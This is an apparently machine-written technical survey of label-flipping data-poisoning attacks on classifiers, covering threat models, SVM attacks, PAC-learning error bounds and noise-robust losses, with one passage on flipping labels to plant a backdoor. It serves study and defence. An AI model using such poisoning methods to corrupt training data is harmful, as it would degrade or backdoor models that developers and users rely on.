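# Random and Optimized Label-Flipping Attacks on Classifiers

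## What label flipping is and how its damage is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In supervised classification, it learns from examples that each pair an input x (such as an email, a photograph, or a sound clip) with a label y, the correct class. A training algorithm fits the classifier to a training set of these examples. The developer then measures how often the classifier errs on a test set, which was not used in training. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes some training labels to wrong classes but leaves the inputs unchanged, and the developer trains the classifier on the corrupted set.

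An outsider can attack a spam filter that learns from user reports, because the mail provider periodically retrains it on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists spam filters among the systems to which outsiders can send corrupted samples directly. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first printed in *Neurocomputing* in 2015) describes an attack that needs only labels, in which someone with an ordinary account mislabels the mail they receive. The attacker might report a rival's newsletters as spam or mark their own advertisements as legitimate.

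*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on training data by whether the attacker modifies the labels, the inputs, or both. A spammer who adds words from ordinary email to spam, so that the filter learns to distrust those words, is modifying inputs, which is outside the scope of this report. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), traces the pure label-flip attack to *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011).

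In the standard threat model, the training set has n examples and the attacker may change at most L of the n labels. L is the budget, often stated as a share of n. The model gives the attacker more access than a real one would have, because he can pick any L messages in the provider's collection, not just those in accounts he controls. A defence that withstands this attacker also withstands the more limited real one, but damage measured under this model may overstate what a real attacker could do.

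### Random flips, chosen flips and label noise

Random flips change the labels of examples drawn by chance, without regard to the classifier. Users who hit the wrong button produce roughly random flips. For chosen flips, an attacker selects the examples whose flipped labels will do the most damage. Much of the literature calls chosen flips adversarial label noise.

Statisticians modelled accidental label errors long before anyone studied attacks, and work on defences often uses their models. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Under uniform noise with K classes and rate δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the other K − 1 classes with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and a rate of 18%, a label has a 2% chance of changing to each wrong class.

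In class-conditional noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class but not on the input, so a K-by-K table describes the noise completely for K classes. For example, users might report 10% of legitimate mail as spam but label only 2% of spam as legitimate. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls noise "asymmetric" when one wrong class is more likely than another. Many defences assume class-conditional noise.

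Under instance-dependent noise, the probability that a label is wrong depends on the input. A handwritten 4 whose open top has filled in is more likely to be labeled 9 than a crisp one, and a newsletter is more likely to be falsely reported as spam than a letter from a friend. Islam and colleagues also found that the noise rate alone does not determine how hard it is to learn from noisy labels. Two popular training methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of their instance-dependent benchmarks in ways they did not when the noise came from fallible raters at comparable rates.

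All these models assume that labels flip at random, but an attacker chooses which ones to flip. He can look at the whole training set, and whether a label is worth flipping depends on which others he flips with it. One can still write any set of chosen flips as extreme instance-dependent noise, with a flip probability of one at the chosen inputs and zero elsewhere, but guarantees that require these probabilities to stay below one half then no longer apply.

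### The support vector machine

Much of the early work on chosen flips attacks one kind of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and answers +1 (say, spam) if the score is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The inputs with score zero form the boundary. Around it lies the margin, the strip of inputs with scores between −1 and +1, whose width is 2/‖w‖. Training finds the w and b that minimize

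½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The first term is smaller when the margin is wider. The second is the sum of the hinge losses, each of which is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin and grows linearly as the point moves from the margin toward the wrong side. The regularization parameter C weights the second term relative to the first, and a large C makes the boundary follow individual labels more closely.

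Before retraining, flipping the label of a spam message with score 3 raises its hinge loss in this sum from 0 to 1 + 3 = 4. Flipping one with score 0.2 raises it from 0.8 to 1.2. The flip far from the boundary thus adds ten times as much loss as the flip near it, and retraining has to adjust to that added loss. The effect is limited, however, because the trained w is a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and no weight can exceed C. The inputs with non-zero weight are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Deleting all the other points would not move the boundary. Flipping a distant, well-classified point typically turns it from a point with no influence into a support vector with the maximum weight, C.

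With a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, the same method produces curved boundaries. Kernels also connect these older results to neural networks. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use the known result that training an infinitely wide network with a suitable margin-based loss is exactly equivalent to training an SVM with a kernel derived from the network. Real networks have finite width, so the SVM only approximates them.

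### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the labels that lead the developer to the worst classifier. Write y for the true labels and z for the labels after the attack. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues state the task, in essence, as follows:

maximize the error of f_z on fresh data, over all labelings z that differ from y in at most L places,

where f_z is the classifier that the training algorithm produces from the inputs x and the labels z.

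This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker has to solve the developer's training problem to score each candidate z. He also cannot compute the error on fresh data, since he does not know the data distribution. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues therefore substitute the regularized loss of f_z on the training inputs with their original labels.

The number of possible combinations of flips is the larger obstacle. In their 2012 conference paper *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the 20 most damaging flips among 300 examples by exhaustive search. They had more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations to check, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Because the problem is NP-hard, practical attacks use shortcuts such as ALFA, from the same paper. The flips these attacks select are usually damaging, but not provably the most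 damaging.

### Six points and two flips

In a small example, we can check every combination of flipped labels by hand. Suppose the inputs x are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and each label y is the sign of its input. The classifier predicts sign(wx) and is trained by least squares, which minimizes the sum of (y − wx)² and gives w = Σxy / Σx². With clean labels, Σxy = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 12 and Σx² = 28, so w = 12/28. Any positive w classifies all six points correctly.

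A flip at x changes the product xy from |x| to −|x|, which lowers the numerator by 2|x| and leaves the denominator at 28. To bring w to zero with a budget of two flips, the attacker must lower the numerator by 12. This requires two inputs whose distances from zero add up to 6, and −3 and 3 are the only such pair.

| Distances of the flipped pair from zero | Number of pairs | w after training | True labels misclassified |
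|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 8/28 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 6/28 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4/28 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 4/28 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 2/28 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | no usable answer |

At w = 0 every score is zero. If zero counts as positive, as in the SVM above, the classifier labels all six points positive and gets half of them wrong, which is no better than random guessing. The other 14 of the 15 possible pairs of flips do no visible harm, so a test of ten random pairs would have about an even chance of missing the failure.

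The random flips reduce w but leave the test error at zero. Averaged over all 15 pairs, w falls to 4/28, a third of its clean value. In the four cases where it falls to 2/28, flipping any one of the remaining correct labels would bring it to zero or below, and the classifier would fail.

The example exaggerates in some respects. Two flips out of six is a very large budget, and squared loss doesn't limit the influence of a distant point, whereas the SVM does. The gap between random and optimized flips also depends on the budget. With three flips there are 20 possible sets, of which 6 reverse every prediction, 8 bring w to zero and only 6 are harmless, so random flips also do plenty of damage.

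### What two results must have in common

An attacker's budget, the number of labels flipped, can be a small share of the whole dataset but a large share of one class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small neural network to tell six kinds of vehicle apart by sound, then relabeled 48 truck recordings as cars. That is 0.5% of the data but about 26% of the trucks in the training set. The attack targeted trucks but picked the 48 recordings at random from that class. Spreading 48 flips at random over the whole dataset would have relabeled only about one truck.

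The same experiment shows why the attacker's aim matters. Cinà and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate attacks, which try to raise the error on test data in general, from targeted attacks, which try to cause errors on particular inputs. Dahme targeted a single class. After the 48 flips, the network classified 95.7% of unseen trucks as cars, on average over three training runs, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If a class makes up 3% of the test set and predictions for the other classes don't change, misclassifying every example in that class lowers overall accuracy by at most three points. Overall accuracy was already a weak measure here because cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would have scored about that. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that simple label flipping may need a large percentage of bad samples to degrade a model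 overall, but is effective against targeted examples.

Flips may also differ in cost. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert assign a cost to flipping each label and cap the attacker's total, though in their experiments every flip costs the same. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume equal costs. That assumption is doubtful for the spam filter, because the attacker can flip labels in his own account at no cost but must break into a stranger's account to flip labels there. Unequal costs can change the result of an attack. In the six-point example, if the flips at −3 and 3 cost two units each and the attacker has a budget of two units, he can no longer do any visible harm.

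The attacker's knowledge is harder to quantify. In the white-box case, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume, he knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. At the other extreme, he knows almost nothing and has to guess. In between, he can train a stand-in model on similar data and hope that flips chosen against it also hurt the real one. He may also know something about the defence. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) is unusually explicit about what each side knows and can do. Its attacker flips 1,500 of 50,000 image labels to plant a backdoor, a visual pattern that later triggers a wrong answer. He knows the pattern but cannot change the training images. The defender sees the images and labels, has no set of examples known to be clean, and may delete suspicious examples once, before training. A second version of the attacker also has the defender's scoring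 code, but may use it only to choose which examples to flip, not which wrong class to give them. The paper therefore treats his success as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

The remaining item is the clean error, the error of the same classifier trained without any flips. In one experiment by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert on artificial data, 20 chosen flips among 100 labels raised an SVM's test error from 3.2% to 32.4%. The 32.4% alone would not show that the attack did damage, because many classifiers err that often on hard data without an attacker. With two equally common classes, the scale effectively ends at 50%, the error rate of guessing. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert point out that a classifier driven above 50% has regained predictive power, since its answers can be reversed, but a provider can use this only if they know the answers need reversing.

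All of these measurements require a test set with true labels. If a provider draws its test messages from the same user reports, it measures how often the classifier agrees with those reports, including the flipped ones. In the six-point example, each of the 14 harmless pairs of flips would then give a measured error of two in six, although the classifier labels all six points correctly.

### The kinds of evidence

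The studies in the following sections include proofs and controlled experiments. A proof applies to every dataset that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a particular dataset meets them. A controlled experiment measures the damage from a particular attack on a particular model. Practical attacks use shortcuts to choose which labels to flip, so the worst-case damage is at least as great as the measured damage and may be greater. Similarly, a defence's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point to a record of heuristic defences that failed under adaptive attack, and NIST describes many of the available mitigations as empirical, meaning that they are used because they appear to work.

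A certificate limits the worst case by proving that a given prediction stays the same under any set of flips up to a stated number, but it holds only for that model, training data and prediction. Simulations of federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, let researchers set the exact number of malicious clients, though the clients are invented. Studies of human annotators record how people mislabel data, carelessly or on purpose, and can test whether the noise models above resemble real mislabeling. Reports from deployed systems can show that someone tried an attack outside the laboratory, but they rarely give the budget or clean error needed to compare it with the experiments.

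## Proofs on how much error flipped labels force

Learning theorists began studying tampered training data in the 1980s, long before anyone attacked an SVM with flipped labels. They asked for the lowest error any learner can guarantee when a fraction η of the training examples is corrupt. In a label-flipping attack, η is the attacker's budget L divided by the number of training examples n.

Most of these proofs use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Inputs come from an unknown distribution, and an unknown target rule labels them. The learner has a class of candidate rules that includes the target and sees a random sample of labeled inputs. Whatever the target and the distribution, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick a rule that errs on at most a share ε of fresh inputs. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning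 From Noisy Examples*, give the example of a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers on sight and wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. Here δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.2. With clean labels and N candidate rules, the official can inspect (1/ε) ln(N/δ) travelers and adopt any rule that fits them all. For 1,000 candidate rules, that is 55 inspections. Linear classifiers form an infinite class, so the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension plays roughly the role of ln N. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

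### Random flips cost data, not accuracy

Angluin and Laird then flip each label independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. There may now be no rule that fits every label, so their learner adopts the rule that disagrees with the fewest. A rule with true error d disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. The probability of this is

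d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The target has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. Any rule with an error of ε or more disagrees with a share of at least η + ε(1 − 2η). Suppose ε is 20%. If 20% of the customs labels are wrong, the target disagrees with 20% of the labels and an unacceptable rule with at least 32%. If 40% are wrong, the target disagrees with 40% and an unacceptable rule with at least 44%.

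Random flips narrow this gap but never close it, so the learner can still reach any accuracy with enough data. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap's size, so Angluin and Laird's bound grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with noiseless labels, the bound requires about 1.6 times as much data at a noise rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%. The learner does not need η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate in the class is an estimate of it.

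The argument holds only if the flip probability is the same for every input. In a counterexample from Angluin and Laird, 10% of inputs are of type a, 90% are of type b, and all of them are truly positive. Noise flips the labels of type a inputs with probability 60% and those of type b inputs with probability 48%. The target therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average noise rate and still below one half. A rule that wrongly classifies type a inputs as negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner will adopt the wrong rule however much data it has.

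Massart noise, or bounded noise, rules this out by requiring the flip probability to stay at or below some η < 1/2 at every input. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) points to an equivalent description in which an adversary is given a random share η of the examples and decides which of their labels to make wrong. The correct label remains the more common one at every input, so with enough data, a learner with unlimited computing time can still get as close to the target as it likes. An adversary who controls a random 10% of the labels therefore forces no lasting error.

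### Malicious noise

In Valiant's 1985 model of malicious noise, examples are again chosen at random for corruption, but the adversary may replace the input as well as the label. The adversary knows the target, the distribution and the state of the learning algorithm. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) prove that a learner can guarantee an error of ε only if the noise rate η is below ε/(1 + ε). The guaranteed error must therefore exceed η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% at a noise rate of 10%.

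Kearns and Li draw positive and negative examples from separate sources, but the idea also works with a single source. Suppose two candidate rules disagree about only one input, which makes up a ninth of the clean data. Nine tenths of the training set is clean, so correctly labeled copies of this input make up 10% of the set. The adversary fills the other 10% with copies that have the opposite label. The learner then sees the input equally often with each label, whichever rule is the target. Whichever label the learner picks for the input is wrong for one of the two targets, and its error for that target is one ninth.

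The 2015 SVM paper by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues mistakenly assigns the limit η/(1 − η) to "stochastic" label noise, citing Kearns and Li. Kearns and Li prove the limit for malicious errors, and they describe random classification noise as more benign, with tolerable rates that approach one half. They do prove a bound of the same form for random noise, but only for learners that see examples of a single class, which may explain the mistake.

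### The attacker who picks his examples

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, let the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number of replacements is random and averages ηn in a sample of n examples. They prove that no learner can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class of rules, and that a learner can get arbitrarily close to 2η if the class has finite VC dimension.

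The proof of this limit needs only label flips. With η = 10%, an attacker can change 100 labels in a training set of 1,000 messages. Suppose 200 of the messages are copies of one newsletter, which rule A classifies as spam and rule B as legitimate, and the two rules agree on everything else. If A is the target, all 200 copies start out labeled "spam", and the attacker changes 100 of them to "legitimate". If B is the target, he does the opposite. In both cases the mail provider receives 100 copies with each label and 800 other messages with correct labels, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from B. A larger sample under the same attack would not help. A learner that settles on A will be wrong about 20% of all mail if the target is B, and vice versa.

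Random flips at the same rate would also change about 100 labels, but only about 20 would fall on the newsletter, leaving the correct label a majority of 180 to 20. The attacker succeeds by putting every flip where the two rules differ.

The same construction works for any region that holds a share 2η of the data, if the attacker flips each label in it with probability one half. But the error is 2η only if the learner has to give one fixed answer for the whole region, as Blanc (2026) shows in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. A filter that tosses a coin for each copy of the newsletter errs on 10% of all mail on average, whether A or B is the target. No learner can guarantee a lower error, because every answer about a newsletter is wrong under exactly one of the two rules, so the errors under A and B add up to 20%. Blanc proves that learners with randomized rules can approach an error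 of η for every class of finite VC dimension, even when the attacker chooses which labels to flip.

If the 200 messages were all different, the learner could toss its coins in advance and store the results. The filter would then be an ordinary deterministic rule with an error near 10%. Forcing the full 2η error therefore requires a "heavy" input, one that recurs often, and a provider could probably check such an input by hand.

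The table gives the lowest error that any learner can guarantee in the worst case, with unlimited data and computing time. The figures in parentheses are for η = 10%.

| What the adversary controls | Deterministic rule | Randomized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; labels flip at random | no lower limit | no lower limit |
| Labels of examples picked by chance (Massart) | no lower limit | no lower limit |
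| Inputs and labels of examples picked by chance (malicious) | η/(1 − η) (11.1%) | half of η/(1 − η) (5.6%) |
| Labels of examples he picks (chosen flips) | 2η (20%) | η (10%) |
| Inputs and labels of examples he picks (nasty) | 2η (20%) | 1.5η (15%) |

By this measure, an adversary gains more from choosing which examples to corrupt than from controlling their inputs. One who chooses the examples and changes only their labels can force nearly twice as much error as one who rewrites randomly chosen examples. Against a randomized rule, control over the inputs still helps the adversary, raising the limit from η to 1.5η. According to Blanc, this advantage disappears if the learner has a trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs, because the learner can then detect that the inputs have changed.

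### What an efficient learner can reach

None of these limits accounts for computing time. A learner that compares every rule in the class with the data will do about as well as the deterministic limits allow, but the comparison may be impractically slow. Angluin and Laird prove that minimizing disagreements with the data is NP-hard even for very simple rules that answer "yes" when every attribute on some list is present. Under random flips, a learner can often avoid this search. For example, Angluin and Laird's algorithm for a larger class of logical formulas tests each clause separately and runs in polynomial time.

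For linear classifiers, which theorists call halfspaces, whether an efficient learner exists depends on the noise model. In their summary of earlier results, Diakonikolas and colleagues write that polynomial-time algorithms for random flips have existed since the 1990s, but that even "weak" learning is intractable when the flips are chosen and nothing is assumed about the distribution of inputs. This means that no efficient algorithm can reliably do even slightly better than guessing. By the newsletter argument, the statistical limit is 10% or 20% when η = 10%, so most of the difficulty here is computational.

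Massart noise lies in between. In 1988 Robert Sloan asked whether an efficient algorithm could learn a class of rules simpler than linear classifiers under this noise. Before 2019 nobody had an efficient algorithm that guaranteed even 49% error when the noise rate was at most 1%. Diakonikolas and colleagues then found one that reaches error η + ε on the noisy labels for all linear classifiers. Its error against the target may be as high as 2η + ε.

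The algorithm minimizes a convex loss, chosen so that the average loss at an input equals its distance from the boundary times (error rate at that input − λ), with λ set close to η. The target's error rate is at most η everywhere, so its total loss is about zero or less, and the same must hold for the minimizer. The minimizer may still be a bad classifier overall, but its error rate must be at most about η in some region far from its boundary. The algorithm keeps the minimizer's answers in that region, sets those inputs aside and repeats on the rest. This produces a list of linear classifiers, each used in its own region. One round would not be enough, as the paper proves that minimizing a single convex loss, such as the hinge loss, over all the data can fail to give even a weak learner under Massart noise.

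The error guarantee of η can be far from the best possible, because the target disagrees with far fewer than a share η of the labels when noise affects only a few inputs. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in general, at least if they use only averages over the data.

Assumptions about the input distribution can improve the guarantees even when an adversary chooses the flips. In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) assume an isotropic log-concave distribution, a family that includes the standard Gaussian in any number of dimensions. Their polynomial-time algorithm reaches error ε under adversarial label noise whenever η is below Cε, for some constant C independent of the dimension d. Without an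 assumption about the distribution, the efficient methods known for malicious noise tolerated a rate of only about ε/d. For 1,000 input features and a desired error of 10%, that is on the order of one corrupt example in 10,000. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it can't be used to predict the error at η = 10%.

Awasthi and colleagues train in stages so that flipped labels far from the decision boundary don't dominate the hinge loss. At each stage, they keep only the inputs in a narrow band around the current boundary, rescale the hinge loss to the width of the band, and search only among classifiers close to the current one. The algorithm loses little by ignoring inputs outside the band, because all the classifiers still under consideration nearly agree on them.

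Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, study whether an adversary who picks his examples is also harder to defeat efficiently, and find that the answer depends on what the learner assumes about the inputs. If the learner has to work for every distribution, an efficient learner for malicious noise with error ε yields an efficient learner for nasty noise with error of about ε(1 − η) + η. Substituting the malicious limit η/(1 − η) for ε gives 2η, so the conversion loses almost nothing. The nasty adversary's extra power is to remove good examples. To the learner, this looks like a different distribution, which it already has to handle.

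If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions (a basic building block of cryptography) exist. Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules in which some of the labels encode a secret key in an error-correcting code. The malicious adversary can add a copy of an example with the opposite label, but the learner can see from the contradiction that this part of the key is unreliable. The nasty adversary uses only label flips, which leave no contradiction to detect. Because the code words consist mostly of 0s, this adversary has enough flips to change every 1 to a 0, which erases the key. This class of rules would not arise in practice, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class behaves the same way.

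### Worst cases and particular classifiers

The proofs of all the lower limits use specially chosen data as well as chosen flips. They need two plausible rules that differ on a region of just the right size. A spam attacker, however, has to work with the mail that exists. If the provider already knows from other information how to classify a newsletter, or if no two plausible rules differ on as much as 2η of the mail, the construction fails and the attacker may achieve less. 2η is therefore not a minimum test error for every attacked classifier. In the experiment on artificial data, for example, flipping 20 chosen labels out of 100 raised an SVM's error to 32.4%, which is below the 2η value of 40%.

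The limits describe the best possible learner, so a particular classifier can do much worse. In the six-point example, the attacker flipped the labels at −3 and 3. The correct rule then disagrees with two of the six labels, the rule that always answers "positive" disagrees with three, and the reversed rule disagrees with four. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements would keep the correct rule and make no errors, but least squares, trained on the same labels, gave no usable answer.

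The limits also apply to the error over all inputs, not the error on each class. In the vehicle-sound experiment, η was 0.5%, so 2η is only 1%. But trucks made up about 2% of the recordings, so a classifier with 1% error could miss half of the trucks.

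## Proofs on noise-robust losses and loss correction

A learner that picks the rule disagreeing with the fewest training labels withstands random flips, but finding that rule often takes too long. Developers instead use a loss that is easier to minimize, such as the hinge loss or, for neural networks, cross-entropy. The proofs in this section concern when minimizing a loss on noisy labels gives as good a classifier as minimizing it on correct ones. Most compare average losses over the whole distribution, which in effect assumes unlimited data.

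### How a little random noise can defeat a convex loss

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, study losses φ(z), where z = y f(x) is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. They assume φ is convex and smooth, never increases, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero as z grows. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) and the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, a popular method for combining weak classifiers, both meet these conditions. For any such loss and any rate of random flips between zero and one half, they construct four examples that a linear classifier can get entirely right, but the linear classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels gets two of them wrong.

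Each example has two features and a true label of positive. One lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is zero, all four scores are positive. On clean labels, training can then keep lowering the loss by raising w₁.

Random flips prevent this, because the loss on a copy of (1, 0) labeled −1 becomes very large as w₁ grows. With the logistic loss and 20% flips, a score of about 1.4 minimizes the expected loss at (1, 0). At that value of w₁, the other three examples have scores near zero, where the loss is still high. Increasing w₂ raises the score at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers each score at (γ, −γ), so the total loss falls. For γ = 0.01, the total loss is lowest at about w₁ = 1.4 and w₂ = 13.7. The two examples at (γ, −γ) then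 score −0.12, so the classifier classifies them as negative.

Angluin and Laird's learner would succeed on the same data with the same linear rules, since the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and the rule above with 50%. The failure comes from combining a convex loss with a linear classifier. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute it to the linear classifier. They prove that training a decision tree or a nearest-neighbor classifier with convex losses of this kind gives the right answers on these examples at any noise rate below one half. Long and Servedio had already noted that a model free to choose any score for each input can give all errors the same loss by using the same low confidence everywhere. However, richer models need more data.

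### Losses that sum to a constant

A developer can also keep the model and change the loss. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, for every prediction, its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant C. Suppose the noise is uniform with rate η, spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes. If the loss with the correct label is L, the losses for all the wrong labels add up to C − L. The expected loss with the noisy label is therefore

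(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L.

The first term is the same for every classifier, and the second is the clean loss times a constant that is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. The classifier with the lowest average loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on noisy ones. With ten classes and 18% noise, the noisy loss is 0.02C + 0.8L. The guarantee holds for noise rates below 90%, the rate at which all ten labels become equally likely. It applies to any distribution of inputs and any set of candidate classifiers, including linear ones.

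A neural network classifier usually outputs a probability for each class. Let u be the probability it gives to the label in the training set. The mean absolute error (MAE) adds up the absolute differences between the output and the target, which is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Since the probabilities add up to one, this equals 2 − 2u, and the losses for all K possible labels add up to 2K − 2 whatever the network predicts.

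Cross-entropy, −ln u, is not symmetric. With two classes, its values for the two labels add up to 1.39 if the network predicts 50% for each, but to 4.62 if it predicts 99% and 1%. A flipped label therefore produces a very large loss when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Ghosh and colleagues tested both losses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Flipping 60% of the training labels at random cut accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with MAE.

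Training with MAE can be slow, however. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) explains that cross-entropy gives an example a weight of 1/u, whereas MAE weights all examples equally. The extra weight on hard examples speeds up learning from clean labels but also makes the network more likely to fit flipped ones. On clean labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data, while one trained with MAE never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes.

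Zhang and Sabuncu propose a compromise, the generalized cross-entropy (1 − u^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero and equals half of MAE at q = 1.

| Loss | Sum over ten labels | Weight of an example with u = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.0 or more, no upper limit | 100 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 11.4 to 12.9 | 4 |
| Half of MAE | always 9 | 1 |

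Because the sum for q = 0.7 is only nearly constant, uniform noise can change the best classifier, but not by much if the noise is moderate. Zhang and Sabuncu prove that the classifier with the lowest noisy loss has a clean loss at most

η(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ηK))

above the best possible. For ten classes and q = 0.7, this is 0.11 at a noise rate of 40%. At 80% it is 1.14, which means little for a loss that never exceeds 1.43.

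### Robust but not always accurate

In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove that only one convex loss for two classes is symmetric, apart from scaling and shifting. It is 1 − y f(x), the hinge loss without the cutoff at zero, so they call it the unhinged loss. Its values for the two labels always add up to 2. Unlike the losses in Long and Servedio's theorem, it has no lower limit, so the developer has to cap the size of the weights. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) extends the uniqueness result to many classes, assuming the loss treats all classes alike. The paper also gives a method for making any loss symmetric. Applying this method to generalized cross-entropy yields a family of losses that runs from the unhinged loss to MAE.

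For a linear classifier with capped weights, minimizing the unhinged loss gives a weight vector in the direction of the average of yx over the training set. In expectation, uniform flips at rate η multiply this average by 1 − 2η without changing its direction. In the six-point example, where the sum of xy is 12, random flips at a rate of 20% would lower the sum to 7.2 on average. Flipping the labels at −3 and 3, the same two flips that defeated least squares, lowers it to zero, and then every w has the same loss. The unhinged loss's guarantee against uniform noise therefore does not extend to chosen flips.

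Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, object that the guarantee is only that noise makes no difference. In their counterexample, all inputs are again labelled positive. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter close to (0, 1) and half at (γ, −2γ). With γ = 0.05, a classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature makes no errors. But the average of yx is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the points at (γ, −2γ) a negative score. Minimizing the unhinged loss therefore gives 50% error on clean labels, and random flips don't change this. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss does reasonably well on natural data.

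### Correcting a loss for known flip rates

If the developer knows the flip rates, almost any loss will do. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume class-conditional noise with two classes, in which positive labels flip with probability ρ₊ and negative ones with probability ρ₋. For a score t and a label y, they look for a corrected loss l̃(t, y) whose average over the random flips equals the original loss l(t, y) with the true label. There is one equation for each true class:

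(1 − ρ₊) l̃(t, +1) + ρ₊ l̃(t, −1) = l(t, +1)

ρ₋ l̃(t, +1) + (1 − ρ₋) l̃(t, −1) = l(t, −1)

To solve for l̃(t, +1), multiply the upper equation by 1 − ρ₋ and the lower one by ρ₊, and subtract:

l̃(t, +1) = [(1 − ρ₋) l(t, +1) − ρ₊ l(t, −1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The formula for l̃(t, −1) is the same with the signs exchanged. If both flip rates are 20%, the corrected loss is

l̃(t, y) = (0.8 l(t, y) − 0.2 l(t, −y)) / 0.6.

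A spam message with a score of 2 has a hinge loss of 0 with the label "spam" and 3 with the label "legitimate". The corrected losses are (0 − 0.6)/0.6 = −1 and (2.4 − 0)/0.6 = 4. Since the label is right 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, which is the loss with the true label.

Because the two averages agree for every classifier, the correction works for linear classifiers as well as richer ones. With limited data, dividing by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ magnifies chance variation, increasingly so as the sum of the two rates approaches one. The corrected hinge loss is also no longer convex, which makes it harder to minimize, whereas the squared and logistic losses stay convex. If the loss is symmetric and both rates are equal, the correction only shifts and rescales it, so symmetric losses work without knowledge of the rate.

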